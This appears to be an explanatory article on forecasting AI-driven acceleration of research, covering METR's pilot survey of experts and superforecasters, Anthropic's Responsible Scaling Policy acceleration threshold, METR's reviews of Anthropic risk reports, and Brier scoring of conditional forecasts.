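The main question was whether effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. That would be a threefold acceleration. For example, if effective compute had grown tenfold a year in the earlier period, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year in the later one.

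Participants then answered again for several hypothetical results about what AI could do:

| Hypothetical result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% (median) | 8% (median) |
| AI does better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% (median) | 18% (median) |
| AI beats humans on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks lasting about a day | Little change | Little change |
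| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | More likely than not | Some remained much more skeptical |

Assuming that AI would reach the top scores on RE-Bench hardly changed the forecasts, because many participants already expected this by 2027. Assuming that AI would succeed at month-long projects narrowed the gap between the groups from 12 points to 2.5, and METR concluded that such success would resolve most of the groups' disagreement. But almost all of the narrowing came from changes in the superforecasters' forecasts.

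Conditional answers also let readers check whether a forecaster is consistent. If success at month-long projects would raise a superforecaster's estimate from 8 to 18 percent, failure must lower it, to about 4 percent if the forecaster gave success a 30 percent chance. The check works only for individuals, since group medians don't have to follow this arithmetic.

The groups disagreed far more about consequences. For events such as global energy use doubling or halving within a year, or a disaster on the scale of COVID, the experts' median estimate was always above 18 percent and the superforecasters' was always below 0.5 percent. Assuming a threefold or tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates but did not close the gap. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply artificial general intelligence. Superforecasters were split on this, and they expected physical barriers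 and human intervention to limit the effects.

METR treats the results as only suggestive because the sample was small and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude. Some participants also seem to have understood the concepts differently. METR's summary may illustrate why, because it also describes the threefold pace informally, as making as much progress every year as was made between the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-5. That period runs from late 2022 to mid-2025, but the formal question used 2018 to 2024.

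### What has happened since the pilot

The threefold question remains open until 2029. METR has since estimated that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled, but it measured progress with a capabilities index, so its estimate can't settle the question, which is about effective compute.

METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and judged that, as of mid-2026, the model likely could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. On an open-ended research task, the model chose poor measures of success. But the tests were too easy to put an upper limit on the model's abilities, so METR also relied on other evidence. Forecasters who make month-long projects a condition therefore need a new test that can show when AI meets it.

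Larger surveys have since shown that AI forecasts can go out of date within weeks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median forecast from experts surveyed in late 2025 was that AI would solve 33 percent of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that the leap was smaller than it looked, because 33 percent meant five of 15 problems and earlier models had already solved three between them.

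Superforecasters are no longer consistently more cautious than experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030. Both groups expected AI to complete tasks of about three and a half hours at the same success rate by the end of 2026. According to Todd, AI had already reached three hours in April, the month the survey began.

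### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic has written a condition of this kind into its safety rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for automated AI research that its models can cross in either of two ways:

- The models could fully replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
- AI progress accelerates dramatically, for reasons that likely relate to the automation of AI research.

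The acceleration test doesn't require full automation. It has two main parts. Anthropic must observe or expect progress in overall capabilities at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI help, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without such help. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than factors such as more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

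Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one year. If effective compute had been growing ninefold per year, it would have to grow 81-fold per year.

Anthropic had to clarify this definition. In February 2026, the policy referred to AI compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Anthropic (2026) explained in April that readers could take this to mean doubling either the rate of AI progress or researchers' productivity, and that it meant only the rate of progress. The difference is large because, by Greenblatt's formula, doubling researchers' productivity (a labor uplift of 2) makes AI progress only about 1.3 times as fast.

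The new wording is still open to dispute. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra concluded that the company had already crossed it. METR's central estimate of 2 just meets the threshold if the baseline is the fastest earlier rate and that rate occurred between March 2024 and October 2025. But if the policy's expected rate means what the rate would have been without AI, the relevant figure is the multiplier of about 1.7, and Anthropic falls short.

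Forecasters using this threshold should specify the baseline and whether they are predicting the acceleration itself or Anthropic's announcement of it. Anthropic decides when it has met the threshold, and outsiders can't see most of the evidence.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

A company that tests only for full automation can miss risks that arise earlier. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low because Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* objected that AI could dramatically speed up progress before research is fully automated. For example, AI might do all the engineering, run all the experiments and analyze the results while people still chose the overall direction.

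METR also criticized the main evidence, a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so an employee who thought the chance was 1 percent would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 45 percent. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1 percent" or letting people enter any percentage.

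Five employees initially gave a higher answer, and Anthropic followed up with them individually. METR warned that such conversations could push people toward lower estimates, although it saw no sign of strong pressure here. Anthropic then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, but METR found that one had never directly answered the question.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any key field.

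According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic's August report put the speed-up below a factor of 2. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, though it thought the models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. Brinsa says Anthropic added in the private version that the speed-up might plausibly exceed 2, so readers of the public version could not tell how close the judgment was.

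### Scoring conditional forecasts

The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent earns 0.25. A conditional forecast gets a score only if its condition comes true. If it doesn't, prediction markets refund the bets.

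If progress accelerates strongly and a lab then reaches the milestone, the forecaster in the first example scores 0.36 on the 40 percent chance of acceleration and 0.09 on the 70 percent chance of the milestone. The 20 percent forecast gets no score, because nobody can observe what would have happened without acceleration. One result also can't show that 70 percent was the right number. That would take many conditional forecasts of about 70 percent whose conditions came true, with the predicted event following in about seven out of ten cases.

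Short-term conditions make it practical to check conditional forecasts. For example, forecasters could estimate the chance that Anthropic's models gain at least 20 points on the company's capabilities index in the second half of 2027 if Claude leads more than half of the company's research by June 2027. At the recent pace, the models would gain about 15 points. People who disagree about the feedback loop should give different estimates, and they would know within about a year whose was closer.

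Scoring causal forecasts is harder because history happens only once. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and replay it many times to see what difference the change makes.

Todd's October 2026 review compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Readers could have corrected for this by assuming that whatever the leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months.

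Todd was also too cautious, although more optimistic than most. Of the five formal forecasts Todd made in August 2025, three fell within the stated range and two were much too slow. In one of the misses, Todd expected AI to solve 32 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030, but it reached 94 percent by September 2026. Todd also gave a 7 percent chance that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems by December 2027. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds up, that forecast gets a Brier score of 0.86.

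Todd's explanation for the misses is a good argument for conditional forecasts. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue or slow to the older trend, and Todd's forecasts were often about halfway between the two. If one trend leads to a score of 20 percent and the other to 60, a forecast of 40 will be wrong whichever trend holds. If Todd had published a forecast for each trend, readers could have switched to the faster trend's forecast as soon as the evidence favored it.

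These misses all went in the same direction, but they are not independent. One faster trend could have caused most of them, so they are weaker evidence about forecasters' general skill than their number suggests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored a broader set of forecasts, which 169 people made in 2022 on 38 questions about subjects including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Superforecasters may therefore have a particular problem with AI, the subject of Todd's review, without being worse forecasters in general.

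A precise forecast can be impossible to score if nobody measures the outcome precisely. Mowshowitz gives Greenblatt's forecast for 2026 as a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times. That looks too low compared with the multiplier of 1.7 implied by METR's central estimates, but at the low end of what METR's team considered unsurprising, the multiplier would be only about 1.2, which is within Greenblatt's range.
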